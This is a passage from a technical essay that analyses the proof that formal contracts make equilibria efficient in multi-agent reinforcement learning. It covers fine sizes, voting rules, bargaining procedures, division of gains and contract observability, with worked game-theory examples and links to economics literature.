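With more agents, the proposer can add a small amount $\varepsilon$ to every other agent's signing payment. Each of them then strictly gains from the contract, and the proposer pays an extra $(n-1)\varepsilon$ in total. The proposer can get as close to its limit as it likes by making $\varepsilon$ small enough. So it can't earn less than the limit in equilibrium, because it could then earn more by choosing a small enough $\varepsilon$.

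This step assumes that agents accept a contract that makes all of them better off. But when they vote simultaneously, they may reject it, because an agent that expects someone else to refuse gains nothing by accepting.

### Agents that remember the offer

The proof also assumes that the rejection value $r_j$ is the same whichever contract the agents refused. That is correct here because a policy depends only on the current state, and the state after a refusal is always $(s_0, 0)$, which does not record the offer. If agents could remember the offer, the theorem could fail, as the following example (not from the paper) shows.

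Two agents, A and B, meet on a narrow road, and each can yield or drive on. If both yield, each gets 3.5. If only one yields, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither yields, both get 0. Welfare is highest when both yield, at 7, but then each agent would rather drive on. In one equilibrium, A drives on and B yields, and in another the roles are reversed. Welfare is 6 in both.

Suppose first that the agents have no memory of the offer, and that after any refusal A drives on and B yields. B's rejection value is then 1, so A can get 6 by proposing that both yield and charging B 2.5 for signing. If instead B drives on after a refusal, its rejection value is 5 and A can get 2, but welfare is 7 in both cases.

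Agents with memory can base their later play on what happened with the contract. If A offers an empty contract, with no transfers, they then play the equilibrium that favours A. If A offers any other contract and B refuses it, they play the equilibrium that favours B. B will therefore accept a non-empty contract only if B gets at least 5, which leaves A with at most 2. A gets 5 by offering the empty contract, and welfare stays at 6. No agent can gain by deviating at any point, so this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with memory, and it is inefficient.

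### The size of the fine

The published proof has two further gaps, both in the step where the agents follow $\pi^*$ after signing the forcing contract. The checks on this step and the repair are also not from the paper.

One gap is that the fine may be too small. An agent following $\pi^*$ could in principle get $-R_{\max}$ at every step, for a total of $-H$. If a single departure changed the game for good, the agent could get $R_{\max}$ at every step from then on, for a total of $H$. So an agent can gain as much as $2H$ from one departure, while the fine is only $H$.

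For example, suppose there are three agents, A, B and C, with $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, so that $H$ is 10. While B works, it gets −1 per step and A and C get 1 each. If B quits, the rewards permanently switch to 1 per step for B and −1 each for A and C. Welfare is highest if B never quits. But B's discounted total is −10 if it always works and 10 if it quits at once. Even after a fine of 10, quitting leaves B with 0, so B signs the contract, takes its signing payment and quits.

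The signing payment must also be large. B gets 10 without a contract and −10 if it works throughout, so it needs a payment worth 20 to accept. If the limit of $H$ on transfers during play also applies to signing payments, the contract space doesn't contain such a payment.

These problems do not arise in games where no reward is negative, such as a version of Cleanup or Harvest without fining beams. In such a game, an agent gets at least 0 by following $\pi^*$ and at most $H$ by deviating from it, so a fine of $H$ is enough to make optimal play an equilibrium.

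A contract that splits all rewards equally at every step can also solve the problem in the example. While B works, A and C each transfer two thirds of a point to B per step, and each agent ends up with one third of a point. If B quits, each agent gets minus one third per step, so B keeps working. An equal split makes optimal play an equilibrium in any Markov game, because each agent earns a fixed share of welfare and can gain only by raising welfare. The required transfers are always smaller than $2R_{\max}$, which is within the published limit whenever $\gamma$ is at least 0.5. The example therefore shows a problem with the fine in the proof but does not refute the theorem.

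### Other equilibria after signing

The other gap would remain even if the fine were large enough to deter a lone deviator. A fine of that size makes following $\pi^*$ an equilibrium under the contract, but not necessarily the only one. The proof needs the agents to follow $\pi^*$ in every equilibrium, because otherwise a proposer might offer the forcing contract, see everyone sign it, and still end up with a bad outcome. A proposer that expected this would have no reason to offer the contract.

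In the Prisoner's Dilemma the gap does no harm, since the fine makes cooperation better whatever the other agent does. In other games, an agent's best action depends on what it expects of the others. In an example with two agents, each chooses X or Y at the first step, and their choices fix their rewards forever. If both choose X, each gets 1 per step. If both choose Y, each gets 0.1, and if they choose differently, each gets −1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the totals are:

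| | B chooses X | B chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses X** | 10, 10 | −10, −10 |
| **A chooses Y** | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

It is jointly optimal for both agents to choose X, and this is already an equilibrium. Both choosing Y is also an equilibrium, but it yields only a tenth of the welfare. Under a forcing contract with a fine of $H = 10$, an agent that chooses Y pays 10 to the other, so the payments cancel if both choose Y.

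| | B chooses X | B chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses X** | 10, 10 | 0, −20 |
| **A chooses Y** | −20, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to choose Y, A gets 1 by choosing Y and 0 by choosing X. The same is true for B, so the bad equilibrium remains under the contract. Splitting rewards equally doesn't help either, because the two agents already get the same reward in every case.

As with the worker who quits, a cleverer contract within the published limit would work. It could keep the fine of 10 for an agent that chooses Y alone, but make A pay B 2 if both choose Y. A would then get −1 by joining B at Y and 0 by choosing X, so it would prefer X whatever B does. B, knowing this, would also choose X. But this contract is tailored to one game, and proving the theorem requires a method that works in every game.

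Economists who study contracts with several parties treat the same problem separately. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025), a survey of settings where a principal pays agents for a joint result, notes that a contract meant to motivate one agent can have other equilibria in which further agents act as well. For the general setting, it reports that every contract has at least one equilibrium. It also gives an algorithm, for a particular class of reward functions, that finds a contract under which every equilibrium brings the principal at least a fixed fraction of the best possible payoff. In *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider* (2025), the extra equilibria come from mutual scepticism. If each party's best action depends on what the others do, their doubts about one another can keep a bad outcome in place. The paper therefore looks for contracts that guarantee a single outcome.

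### A larger fine

A larger fine closes both gaps. Each agent that departs from $\pi^*$ pays $F$, divided equally among the other $n-1$ agents, even if several depart in the same step. The aim is to choose $F$ large enough that no equilibrium under the contract contains a departure.

1. An agent that always follows $\pi^*$ pays no fines, though it may receive some. Its reward is at least $-R_{\max}$ per step, so it earns at least $-H$ in total. In equilibrium, every agent therefore earns at least $-H$ from any state onwards, because it could always switch to following $\pi^*$.
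2. Fines move reward between agents without adding any, so all $n$ agents together earn at most $nH$. If the other $n-1$ agents earn at least $-H$ each, a single agent can earn at most $nH + (n-1)H = (2n-1)H$.
3. Suppose that in some equilibrium, an agent departs from $\pi^*$ in some state. It pays $F$ at once. Apart from the fines it receives from others in that step, its reward for the step and everything it earns later come to at most $(2n-1)H$.
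4. If the agent follows $\pi^*$ in that step and ever after, it earns at least $-H$, again apart from the fines it receives in that step. Those fines are the same in both cases, since the agents act at the same time and nobody can react to the departure until the next step.
5. Departing can therefore be worthwhile only if $(2n-1)H - F \ge -H$, which means $F \le 2nH$.

If $F$ is larger than $2nH$, no agent departs from $\pi^*$ in equilibrium. Following $\pi^*$ is an equilibrium because a lone deviator gains at most $2H$ before the fine. So optimal play is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium after signing.

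The fine has to grow with the number of agents because the agents collect each other's fines. An agent might accept a fine if it expected to collect large fines from the others later, and it could collect more if there were more agents. Step 2 puts a limit on that income.

The theorem must therefore require the contract space to contain all contracts with transfers up to some $F$ above $2nH$, where the published version has $H$. This bound also covers signing payments, since no agent has to pay or receive more than $2(n-1)H$ at signing. A proposer whose forcing contract is accepted can then count on optimal play, and the rest of the proof works as before, apart from the question of how agents vote.

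A fine above $2nH$ is always enough, but it is often far larger than necessary. In the game with X and Y, $2nH$ is 40, while any fine above 11 would remove the bad equilibrium. If rewards are never negative, the same steps give a threshold of $nH$, because an agent that follows $\pi^*$ earns at least 0.

Even the lower threshold is very large by the standards of Cleanup. With five agents, apples worth 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it comes to 500 apples for a single wrong action. An agent that ate an apple at every step would need half of a 1,000-step episode to earn that much. In equilibrium no agent departs from $\pi^*$, so no agent is fined. But learners explore by trying actions more or less at random, and under this contract almost every random action would incur the 500-apple fine.

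## Who may propose, who may refuse, and who gains

A fine large enough to keep every agent on the optimal policies has no effect until the agents sign the contract that imposes it. Whether every equilibrium is efficient therefore also depends on the rules for how agents vote, who may make an offer, and when. These rules also determine who gains.

### When everyone expects a refusal

The simultaneous, unanimous vote in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* leaves room for an equilibrium in which the agents never sign anything, as a check on the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. (The check is not from the paper.) Suppose A and B have these policies:

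- A proposes the fine of 1.5 for defecting.
- Both refuse every contract, whatever its terms.
- Without a contract, both defect.
- If a contract were in force, both would play a Nash equilibrium of the game with its transfers.

Each agent gets −2, and neither can do better alone. Without a contract, defecting is dominant. Under a contract, the agents play an equilibrium by construction. That leaves the vote, which for the fine of 1.5 leads to these rewards, with A's first:

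| | B accepts | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | −1, −1 | −2, −2 |
| **A refuses** | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

If B refuses, A gets −2 whichever way it votes, and the same is true for B if A refuses. A can't gain by proposing something else, since both would refuse that too. No agent gains by deviating alone in any state, so this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Welfare is −4, although A has proposed a contract that would raise it to −2.

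Taken literally, the theorem is therefore false when the agents vote simultaneously. A richer contract space would not help, because the agents would refuse every contract in it. Requiring subgame perfection doesn't help either, since an agent loses nothing by refusing if another agent also refuses. Larger games have the same problem. In Cleanup, five agents that each expect another to refuse can keep refusing while the river stays dirty.

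Haupt and colleagues repeat the claim in the abstract of the 2024 journal version, where they describe the agreements as voluntary. That description fits both a simultaneous vote and a vote in turn, but a simultaneous vote alone is not enough to make the claim true.

### Repairing the vote

The simplest repair is to let the agents vote one after another, with each seeing the earlier votes. If A has accepted the fine, B's vote decides the outcome. B gets −1 by accepting and −2 by refusing, so it accepts. A can foresee this and accepts too. In a larger group, the last voter accepts a contract that benefits it if everyone before it has accepted. The voter before that can count on this, and so on back to the first. Any contract that makes every agent strictly better off therefore passes. The proof relies on this result when the proposer adds a small bonus to the signing payments. The designer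 only has to add a record of who has accepted so far to the voting state.

*Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (Okada, 2018) uses this procedure in a closely related model, where players bargain over payments that depend on their actions. The other players respond to each offer in turn, and the order in which they respond does not critically affect the result.

Another repair is to keep the simultaneous vote but assume that no agent casts a weakly dominated vote, meaning one that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. In the table above, refusing is weakly dominated because it makes no difference if the other agent refuses and lowers the agent's payoff by 1 if the other accepts. Both agents therefore accept under this assumption, but it isn't part of the definition of subgame-perfect equilibrium.

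Learners come close to satisfying this assumption, since they sometimes accept at random while they explore. But the incentive can be very weak. If five agents each accept an offer 10% of the time, an agent's own acceptance matters only when the other four all accept, which happens in one vote out of 10,000. Sampling a single voter per offer during training would avoid this by making that vote decisive.

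Taking the vote away from the proposer prevents deadlock between two agents, because the one responder then decides, but with three or more agents the responders can still deadlock.

An appendix to the 2023 text also considers acceptance by a majority. This does not remove the bad equilibrium, because if three agents all refuse and two votes are needed, one agent switching to accept changes nothing. A majority rule also creates a new problem, because the proposer no longer has to compensate everyone. In an invented example, A can propose one of two plans to B and C. The first plan gives each agent 4, and the second gives A and B 5 each and C nothing. Each agent's rejection value is 3, and a contract can charge an agent at most 3 in total.

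If A needs everyone's consent, it has to leave B and C with 3 each. It then keeps 6 under the first plan and 4 under the second, so it picks the first, which has the higher welfare. If B's vote is enough, A can charge C the full 3 under either plan. A then gets 8 under the first plan (its own 4, plus 1 from B and 3 from C) and 10 under the second (its own 5, plus 2 from B and 3 from C). So A picks the second plan, welfare falls from 12 to 10, and C ends up with −3. The theorem relies on unanimous consent because it forces the proposer to take everyone's losses into account.

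### Offers that come later

The appendix to the 2023 text covers a more general game that allows repeated offers. The theorem still holds in this game if the same agent makes all the offers (Proposition A.1).

An agent that refuses the first offer may now receive later ones instead of having to play the original game to the end, so its rejection value includes what it expects from those offers. The limit on the proposer's earnings still applies when rejection values are defined this way. The proposer can reach that limit with its first offer by proposing a forcing contract for the whole game, so it gains nothing by waiting.

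With several proposers, equilibria can be inefficient, as Example A.2 in the same appendix shows. This can happen when an agent wastes resources to get better terms from someone else's later offer. Suppose there are two stages. In the first, no contract is possible, and agent 1 can spend 3 to raise its own rejection value from 0 to 4. In the second, agent 2, whose rejection value is 0, makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer on a joint project worth 10.

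| | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 spends nothing** | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Agent 1 spends 3** | 4 − 3 = 1 | 6 | 7 |

Agent 1 is better off spending the 3, although doing so produces nothing and only increases its share of the 10. The contract in the second stage is efficient, but Agent 1 has already spent the 3 by then.

This outcome depends on two conditions. First, agent 2 makes the later offer. If agent 1 made it, agent 1 would get the full 10 and have no reason to strengthen its position. Second, agent 1 can act before any contract is possible. If agent 2 could make an offer at the start, it could pay agent 1 slightly more than 1 not to spend the money, and keep almost 9 instead of 6. A single proposer can always do this if it can make an offer before anyone acts. But if a designer lets agents negotiate only halfway through an episode, the agents have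 a reason to use the first half to improve their terms.

### Bargaining in economics

Under the Coase theorem, the outcome is the same whichever side the law favors, provided that rights are well defined and transacting costs nothing. Medema and Zerbe (1998), in *The Coase Theorem*, trace these conditions to the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 article. His colleague George Stigler coined the theorem's name in a 1966 textbook. According to Medema (2020), economists still disagree about how to state the theorem and how far it applies to real problems. Some want to make it the default for policy on pollution and similar harms, while one critic said it applies only in a "fairyland" without transaction costs.

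One of Coase's examples is a steel mill that harms a nearby laundry, and Okada gives it numbers. The mill chooses an output $x$ between 0 and 1. It earns $1 - (1-x)^2$ and the laundry earns $1 - x$. Left alone, the mill produces 1, so it earns 1 and the laundry earns 0. Their total earnings are highest, at 1.25, when the output is 0.5, where the mill earns 0.75 and the laundry 0.5. The laundry can therefore pay the mill 0.25 to halve its output and still be 0.25 better off.

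If the laundry instead had a right to clean air, the mill would start from an output of 0, where it gets 0 and the laundry gets 1. The best total would still be 1.25, at the same output of 0.5, but the mill would have to pay the laundry. Who holds the legal right affects who pays but not the output. Rejection values play the same role in the contracting game as legal rights do here, because they set what each agent can insist on.

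The theorem on formal contracts specifies a bargaining procedure, which Coase left open. Economists who tried other procedures found that the details of the procedure matter a great deal.

In *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005), all players simultaneously make binding promises to pay each other amounts that depend on everyone's actions, and then play the game. A promise doesn't need the recipient's consent, so a player who does not want a payment can only cancel it by promising to return the same amount. Even with complete information and costless contracts, the outcome is not always efficient.

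Suppose each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma promises to pay the other 1.5 if it defects. The rewards are then the same as under the contract with the fine, and both agents cooperate. But A would do better to promise nothing. Only B would then face the fine, so B would still cooperate, while A could defect and get 0 instead of −1. This pair of promises is therefore not stable. Other promises may be, since Jackson and Wilkie show only that efficiency isn't guaranteed.

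A formal contract avoids the problem because it binds both agents or neither. The timing of offers also matters. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, a two-player follow-up, more of the efficient outcomes of a certain type survive in equilibrium when players take turns making binding offers than when they make them simultaneously.

### Staying out of the agreement

Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016), in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, require consent but also consider negotiations that players can stay out of. Those who take part propose contracts and decide independently which to sign. A contract becomes binding once everyone who might pay or receive something under it has signed, so it can bind some players and leave out the rest.

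Signing has the same coordination problem as the simultaneous vote, because players may not sign a good contract if they expect others not to. Ellingsen and Paltseva rule this out by considering only consistent equilibria, in which players never settle, at any stage, on an equilibrium when another available one is better for all of them. All consistent equilibria are efficient with two players, but some games with more players and voluntary participation have only inefficient ones.

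In an example from their paper, which Okada retells, four players each own an amount $M$ and decide how much of it to contribute to a public good. Each unit contributed costs the contributor 1 and gives each of the four players 0.4. Without a contract, nobody contributes, so each player keeps $M$. If all four sign a contract to contribute everything, each gets $4 \times 0.4M = 1.6M$.

If player 1 stays out, the other three still gain by signing a contract among themselves, because each unit one of them contributes returns $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$ units to the three together. Each of them gets $1.2M$. Player 1 gets the same $1.2M$ from the public good and also keeps its own $M$, for a total of $2.2M$, so it has no reason to join for $1.6M$.

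If a second player also left, the remaining two would together gain only 0.8 from each unit they contributed, so they would contribute nothing. The second player would end up with $M$ instead of $1.2M$, so they are better off staying in. With equal shares inside the agreement, three players sign and one stays out. The total is $5.8M$, compared with $6.4M$ if everyone took part.

In the contract-augmented game, player 1 could not do this, because its refusal would cancel the contract for everyone and leave it with $M$. The threat of cancellation deters refusal only if the other three players can't sign a smaller contract afterwards. They would like to, but the game doesn't allow it. Agents that could set up new contracts among themselves at any time would be closer to the situation that Ellingsen and Paltseva describe. In Cleanup, one agent could then sign nothing and stay in the orchard while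 the others paid somebody to clean.

Changing who controls the resources can help. Ellingsen and Paltseva point out that players cannot free-ride on an agreement in this way if they do not own all their actions, and that joint ownership of an asset can be more efficient than individual ownership. If the orchard belonged to the whole group, for example, the group could keep out an agent that hadn't signed.

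Okada is more optimistic about voluntary participation because his model lets players renegotiate. In the public goods example, the outsider and the three contributors would together gain $0.6M$ if all four contributed fully. If they agree to do so and split the gain equally, the outsider gets $2.35M$ and the others get $1.35M$ each. In Okada's model, players who stayed out can join in a later round, and the existing contract stays in place unless everyone in the enlarged group agrees to a new one. After each agreement that leaves someone out, there is a small chance that negotiations end.

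If that chance is small enough, there is an efficient equilibrium in which everyone joins at once. Under a further condition on the gains available to larger groups, everyone eventually joins in every equilibrium where behaviour depends only on the current participants and contract. Because this may take time, negotiations could still end before everyone has joined.

People also seem reluctant to sign unless everyone else does. Okada cites a 2009 experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues in which groups of four could set up an institution to provide a public good. About 75% of the institutions the groups formed included all four members. Refusing a partial agreement works much like a self-imposed unanimity rule.

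### How the gain is divided

Under the theorem, the other agents get exactly their rejection values and the proposer gets everything else. As an invented example, suppose each of the five agents in Cleanup would get 2 apples' worth of reward without a contract, and the best possible total is 60. The proposer then gets $60 - 4 \times 2 = 52$ and the others still get 2 each, including those that spend the whole episode cleaning the river.

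*Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict* reports experiments in which one person could offer another a payment to settle before a costly conflict. In theory, responders accept binding offers that strongly favour the proposer. Binding payments did reduce conflict in the experiments, but 30% of responders rejected them, even though the offers were more equal than predicted.

Learners that care only about reward have no such objection, but they can misjudge an offer. If a contract gives an agent only slightly more than it would get by refusing, the agent will refuse when it slightly underestimates the contract's value. It may also accept a bad contract whose value it overestimates. A less extreme division would leave a larger margin for these errors.

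### Capping the transfers

The 2023 text discusses capped transfers as well as several proposers. The cap must cover all transfers, because if it covers only the signing payment, a proposer can put the charge elsewhere in the contract. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, A could take the whole gain without any signing payment by requiring B to pay A 1 whenever both cooperate, as long as the fine for defecting is high enough.

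If signing payments are banned and all other transfers are capped at 1.5, A can charge B at most 0.5 for mutual cooperation. If A charged more, B would rather defect and pay the maximum fine of 1.5. With a charge of 0.5, A gets −0.5 and B gets −1.5, so B keeps a quarter of the total gain of 2. At a cap of 1, A can't charge anything and the two share the gain equally. Below 1, the fine is too small to deter defection, and the agents stop cooperating. To pick a good cap here, a designer would need to know how much each agent gains by defecting.

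In other games, a cap on transfers makes things worse without helping the responder. Suppose the steel mill and the laundry may transfer at most 0.1 in total, and the mill has the right to produce as much as it likes.

| | Output | Mill | Laundry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Laundry proposes, no cap** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| **Mill proposes, no cap** | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
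| **Laundry proposes, cap of 0.1** | 0.68 | 1 | 0.22 | 1.22 |
| **Mill proposes, cap of 0.1** | 0.9 | 1.09 | 0 | 1.09 |

With payments capped at 0.1, the laundry can propose to pay only for a cut in output that costs the mill at most 0.1. When the mill proposes, it collects the full 0.1 in return for the smallest cut that the laundry will pay that much for. The laundry then gains nothing, just as without the cap, and most of the possible gain disappears because the mill responds to the cap by offering a smaller cut.

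### Drawing the proposer by lot

Choosing the proposer by lottery can divide the gains more equally without limiting the contracts. The contract-augmented game starts in a state that specifies the proposer, so the designer could choose one at random, with equal chances, before play begins. If the theorem holds for each possible proposer, with the vote and the fine repaired, then welfare is at its maximum whichever agent is chosen.

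Let $S = W^* - \sum_j r_j$ be the total gain from contracting, where $W^*$ is the highest possible welfare and $r_j$ is agent $j$'s rejection value. Agent $i$ gets $r_i + S$ if it wins the lottery and $r_i$ if it loses. With $n$ agents, it can expect

$$\frac{1}{n}(r_i + S) + \frac{n-1}{n}\,r_i = r_i + \frac{S}{n}.$$

Every agent therefore has the same expected gain. In the Cleanup example, $S$ is 50, and each agent expects $2 + 10 = 12$. Agents' total rewards can still differ, because an agent with a higher rejection value expects more. The calculation assumes that the rejection values don't depend on who proposed, and that no agent can act before the draw to improve its position.

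In any single episode, one agent still ends with 52 and each of the others with 2. Okada shows how to narrow this gap. In the version of his model where everyone takes part, a rejected offer usually leads to another round with a newly drawn proposer, and negotiations end without a contract only with probability $\varepsilon$.

In the Cleanup example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an agent that refuses an offer has a 10% chance of getting 2 and a 90% chance of another round, which is worth 12 on average. Refusing is therefore worth $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 12 = 11$, so the proposer must offer the others 11 each and keeps $60 - 4 \times 11 = 16$. The average is still 12, but winning the draw now matters much less. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, everyone's reward approaches 12 regardless of who proposes. Economists call this division the Nash bargaining solution. If the agents have unequal chances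 of being the proposer, they share the gain in proportion to those chances.

In this model, the right to propose passes from one player to another without the waste in the two-stage example. The players do nothing but bargain between offers, so nobody can spend money on a better position.

### A principal that dislikes inequality

Another approach changes the proposer's objective. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) studies a proposer, which economists call a principal, that takes no part in the game. At every step, it offers all agents the same share of the reward they collect and keeps the rest. An agent that rejects the offer stays where it is for that step and gets nothing.

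They tested this in a version of the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent move around a small grid and pick up coins. A coin is worth 1 to the agent of the same colour and 0.2 to the other, so it loses most of its value if the wrong agent takes it. Every reward is multiplied by 1.25 for the red agent and 0.75 for the blue one, and the principal doesn't know these multipliers. An agent loses 0.01 for each step in which it acts.

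The researchers compared four kinds of principal. The greedy one is rewarded only for its own profit, and another pays out a fixed two thirds. The other two are less selfish. One also gets a bonus in proportion to what the agents collect, and the other is penalized in proportion to the variance of wealth among all three parties. The table gives averages over three training runs, using the best of the three tested weights for each bonus or penalty. Equality is 1 minus the Gini index, so 1 means everyone has the same amount.

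| Principal | Equality | Welfare | Wealth of the poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (two agents only) | 0.95 | 45.7 | 18.3 |
| Greedy | 0.64 | 8.6 | −0.3 |
| Fixed share | 0.95 | 44.9 | 11.0 |
| Bonus for agents' output | 0.87 | 44.3 | 7.5 |
| Penalty for unequal wealth | 0.99 | 45.3 | 14.7 |

The penalty led to almost equal wealth with hardly any loss of welfare, and its results varied little from run to run. But the principal counts as one of the three parties, so it ends up with about a third of the wealth even though it collects no coins. Welfare and the wealth of the poorest were both highest without a principal. The experiment is therefore evidence about how a principal's goals affect the division of wealth, but it gives no reason to add a principal to this game. The penalty also ignores differences in skill and effort, as Tłuczek and colleagues acknowledge.

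The greedy principal's result doesn't contradict the theorem that a greedy proposer makes the outcome efficient, because the principal in this experiment can offer only a share of the reward. It can't give the agents strong incentives and then recover the profit through a signing payment. It also learned badly, even judged by its own profit. All three parties together ended up with 8.6, whereas a principal that simply kept a third of the coins' value would have made about 15 alone. Tłuczek and colleagues warn that a principal that learns faster than the agents can cut their share before they have learned to refuse, so they gave it a lower learning rate.

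### Adding up rewards

All these comparisons use welfare, the sum of everyone's rewards, which assumes that one point of reward counts the same for every agent. But the scale of an agent's reward is partly arbitrary. If a designer doubled all of B's rewards in Cleanup, B would act as before in the original game, because the same policies would maximise its reward. However, an apple would now add 2 to welfare if B ate it and 1 if anyone else did, so under the jointly optimal policies B might stay in the orchard while the others clean the river.

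The sum of rewards is a natural target only if agents can transfer reward one to one. Without payments, the steel mill's output of 1 is still Pareto efficient, a weaker standard than maximizing the sum, because any cut would leave the mill worse off. An output of 0.5 is better for both only if the laundry can compensate the mill.

When agents are trained on numerical rewards, the environment can move a point of reward from one agent to another, and each agent will value that point like any other. If the agents act on behalf of people, the rewards stand for money or something else people value, and a payment may hurt a poor person more than it helps a rich one. A contract can then maximise the sum of rewards and still leave the people worse off overall.

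## What a contract can observe and express

The theorem that every equilibrium is efficient requires the contract space to contain every contract up to a certain size of transfer. Most of these contracts are enormous. They can also attach a payment to any action by any agent in any state, so whoever enforces them has to observe everything that happens. With smaller contracts, or contracts that depend on less information, agents may lose some or all of the gain from contracting.

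### The size of a full contract

A contract specifies one transfer vector for every combination of a state and a joint action. With $|S|$ states and $|A_i|$ actions for agent $i$, that makes

$$|S| \times |A_1| \times \dots \times |A_n|$$

vectors, each with $n-1$ numbers to choose (the last one follows, because they sum to zero). Suppose an orchard has 50 squares, each with or without an apple. That alone gives $2^{50}$ states, or about $10^{15}$. Five agents with eight actions each have 32,768 joint actions, so a full contract needs about $3.7 \times 10^{19}$ vectors, before counting the agents' positions or the waste in the river.

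Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) object that contracts over joint actions are burdensome, because an agent must work out what it would agree to for every joint action in every state. They make the same objection to payments for individual actions. They add that if writing a contract is costly, agents bear the cost at each step in which they enter one. Agents sign a formal contract only once, so this last objection doesn't apply to formal contracts, but the other two do.

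Their alternative is a single agreement, made before play, in which each agent commits to giving the others fixed shares of its future reward. With $n$ agents, this takes at most $n(n-1)$ numbers, however many states the game has. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, suppose each agent keeps a share $k$ of its own reward and passes on the rest, losses included. Against a cooperator, an agent gets −1 by cooperating and $-3(1-k)$ by defecting. Against a defector, it gets $-3k$ by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Cooperating is at least as good in both cases if $k$ is at most 2/3, so each agent has to give up at least a third of its reward. Willis and colleagues show that large enough shares resolve any social dilemma as they define it, but in some games with many players the agents may have to share almost all of their reward.

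But a contract is easier to write down than its number of entries suggests. A payment per piece of waste determines a transfer in every state, but it is a single number. A forcing contract amounts to "follow $\pi^*$ or pay the fine", which is short if the agents already have $\pi^*$ as a program. Finding a good contract among so many is harder, especially for a proposer that learns by trial and error, so the tests of formal contracts let the proposer choose only one number.

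### Detectable deviations

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* partly solves the size problem. If a game has detectable deviations, a contract space with $|S|^2$ dimensions is enough. Transfers then depend on the current state and the next one, not on the actions between them.

A game has detectable deviations if the next state reveals whether an agent deviated from the optimal policies, and which agent it was. To write this out for a lone deviator, let $a^*$ be the joint action that $\pi^*$ prescribes in state $s$, and let $N(s, a)$ be the set of states that can follow $s$ when the agents take joint action $a$. If agent $i$ alone switches to another action $a_i'$, the result must be a state that could not have followed if everyone had obeyed:

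$$N\big(s, (a_i', a^*_{-i})\big) \cap N(s, a^*) = \emptyset.$$

And if a different agent $j$ is the one that switches, to $a_j'$, the result must be a state that agent $i$ could not have caused:

$$N\big(s, (a_i', a^*_{-i})\big) \cap N\big(s, (a_j', a^*_{-j})\big) = \emptyset.$$

Both conditions have to hold in every state, for every pair of agents and every wrong action. The next state doesn't have to reveal which wrong action the agent took, since the fine can be the same for all of them.

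This is enough to make optimal play an equilibrium, because an equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one agent at a time. To exclude bad equilibria as well, the larger fine that closes the gaps in the published proof must apply to every deviator, even when several deviate at once, so the next state would have to identify them all.

In the full version of Cleanup, the state records every agent's position, so the next state shows whether an agent walked to the orchard instead of the river. It doesn't show whether an agent fired its cleaning beam at clean water instead of standing still, because both actions lead to the same state. Strictly speaking, Cleanup therefore fails the condition, although that deviation is harmless.

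A contract that sets transfers by pairs of consecutive states needs $|S|^2$ transfer vectors, which is fewer than the full contract needs only if the game has fewer states than joint actions. In a game with 100 states and 32,768 joint actions, the number falls from 3.3 million to 10,000. But grid games usually have many more states than joint actions. In the orchard with 50 squares, $|S|^2$ is about $10^{30}$, far more than the number of vectors in the full contract. A contract could leave out pairs of states that never follow each other, which is most of them. The more useful consequence of basing transfers on states is that the enforcer needs to observe only the states, not the agents' actions.

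### When nobody can tell who shirked

Contracts in economics usually pay for outcomes, not actions. If outcomes are partly random, it may be impossible to infer the actions from them, as *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. Even without randomness, an outcome that several agents produce together may not reveal what each of them did. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982).

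Two agents, A and B, each work or shirk. Working adds 2 to their joint output and reduces the worker's reward by 1.5. A contract can depend only on the output. If both work, welfare is $4 - 3 = 1$. If one works it is 0.5, and if neither does it is 0, so both should work. If they divide the output equally, their rewards are as follows, with A's first.

| | B works | B shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **A works** | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 1 |
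| **A shirks** | 1, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Each agent does better by shirking, whatever the other does. A different division can't fix this. Let $x_A(y)$ and $x_B(y)$ be what A and B receive when the output is $y$, with $x_A(y) + x_B(y) = y$. One of these amounts may be negative, and they can be as large as the agents like. If both work and A stops, the output falls from 4 to 2. So A keeps working only if

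$$x_A(4) - 1.5 \ge x_A(2),$$

and B only if $x_B(4) - 1.5 \ge x_B(2)$. Adding the two inequalities gives $4 - 3 \ge 2$, which is false. No contract that depends on output alone can make it an equilibrium for both to work with certainty.

An output of 2 shows that someone shirked but not who, so only half of the detectable deviations condition holds. If the output also identified the shirker, a fine of 1 on top of the equal division would be enough.

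### Ways around the team problem

Holmström's remedy was to punish the whole group. If each agent gets 2 when the output is 4 and nothing otherwise, an agent that shirks saves 1.5 in effort but loses 2. But when the output is 2, somebody outside the team has to take it or throw it away. A formal contract can't do this, because its transfers must cancel out among the agents. Both agents shirking also remains an equilibrium, because an agent that worked alone would get −1.5.

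Sharing the costs as well as the output would also get both agents to work. If A and B split everything equally, each gets 0.5 when both work and 0.25 when only one does, so each prefers to work. This is the fixed-share agreement of Willis and colleagues, with each agent keeping half. However, whoever enforces it must be able to observe what each agent's effort cost, and an agent would gain by exaggerating its own cost.

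With randomisation, the agents can come close to the optimum using output alone. Suppose B always works, while A works 95% of the time and shirks otherwise. The output is then never 0 unless B has shirked, which allows the contract to single out B:

| Output | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 20 | −20 |

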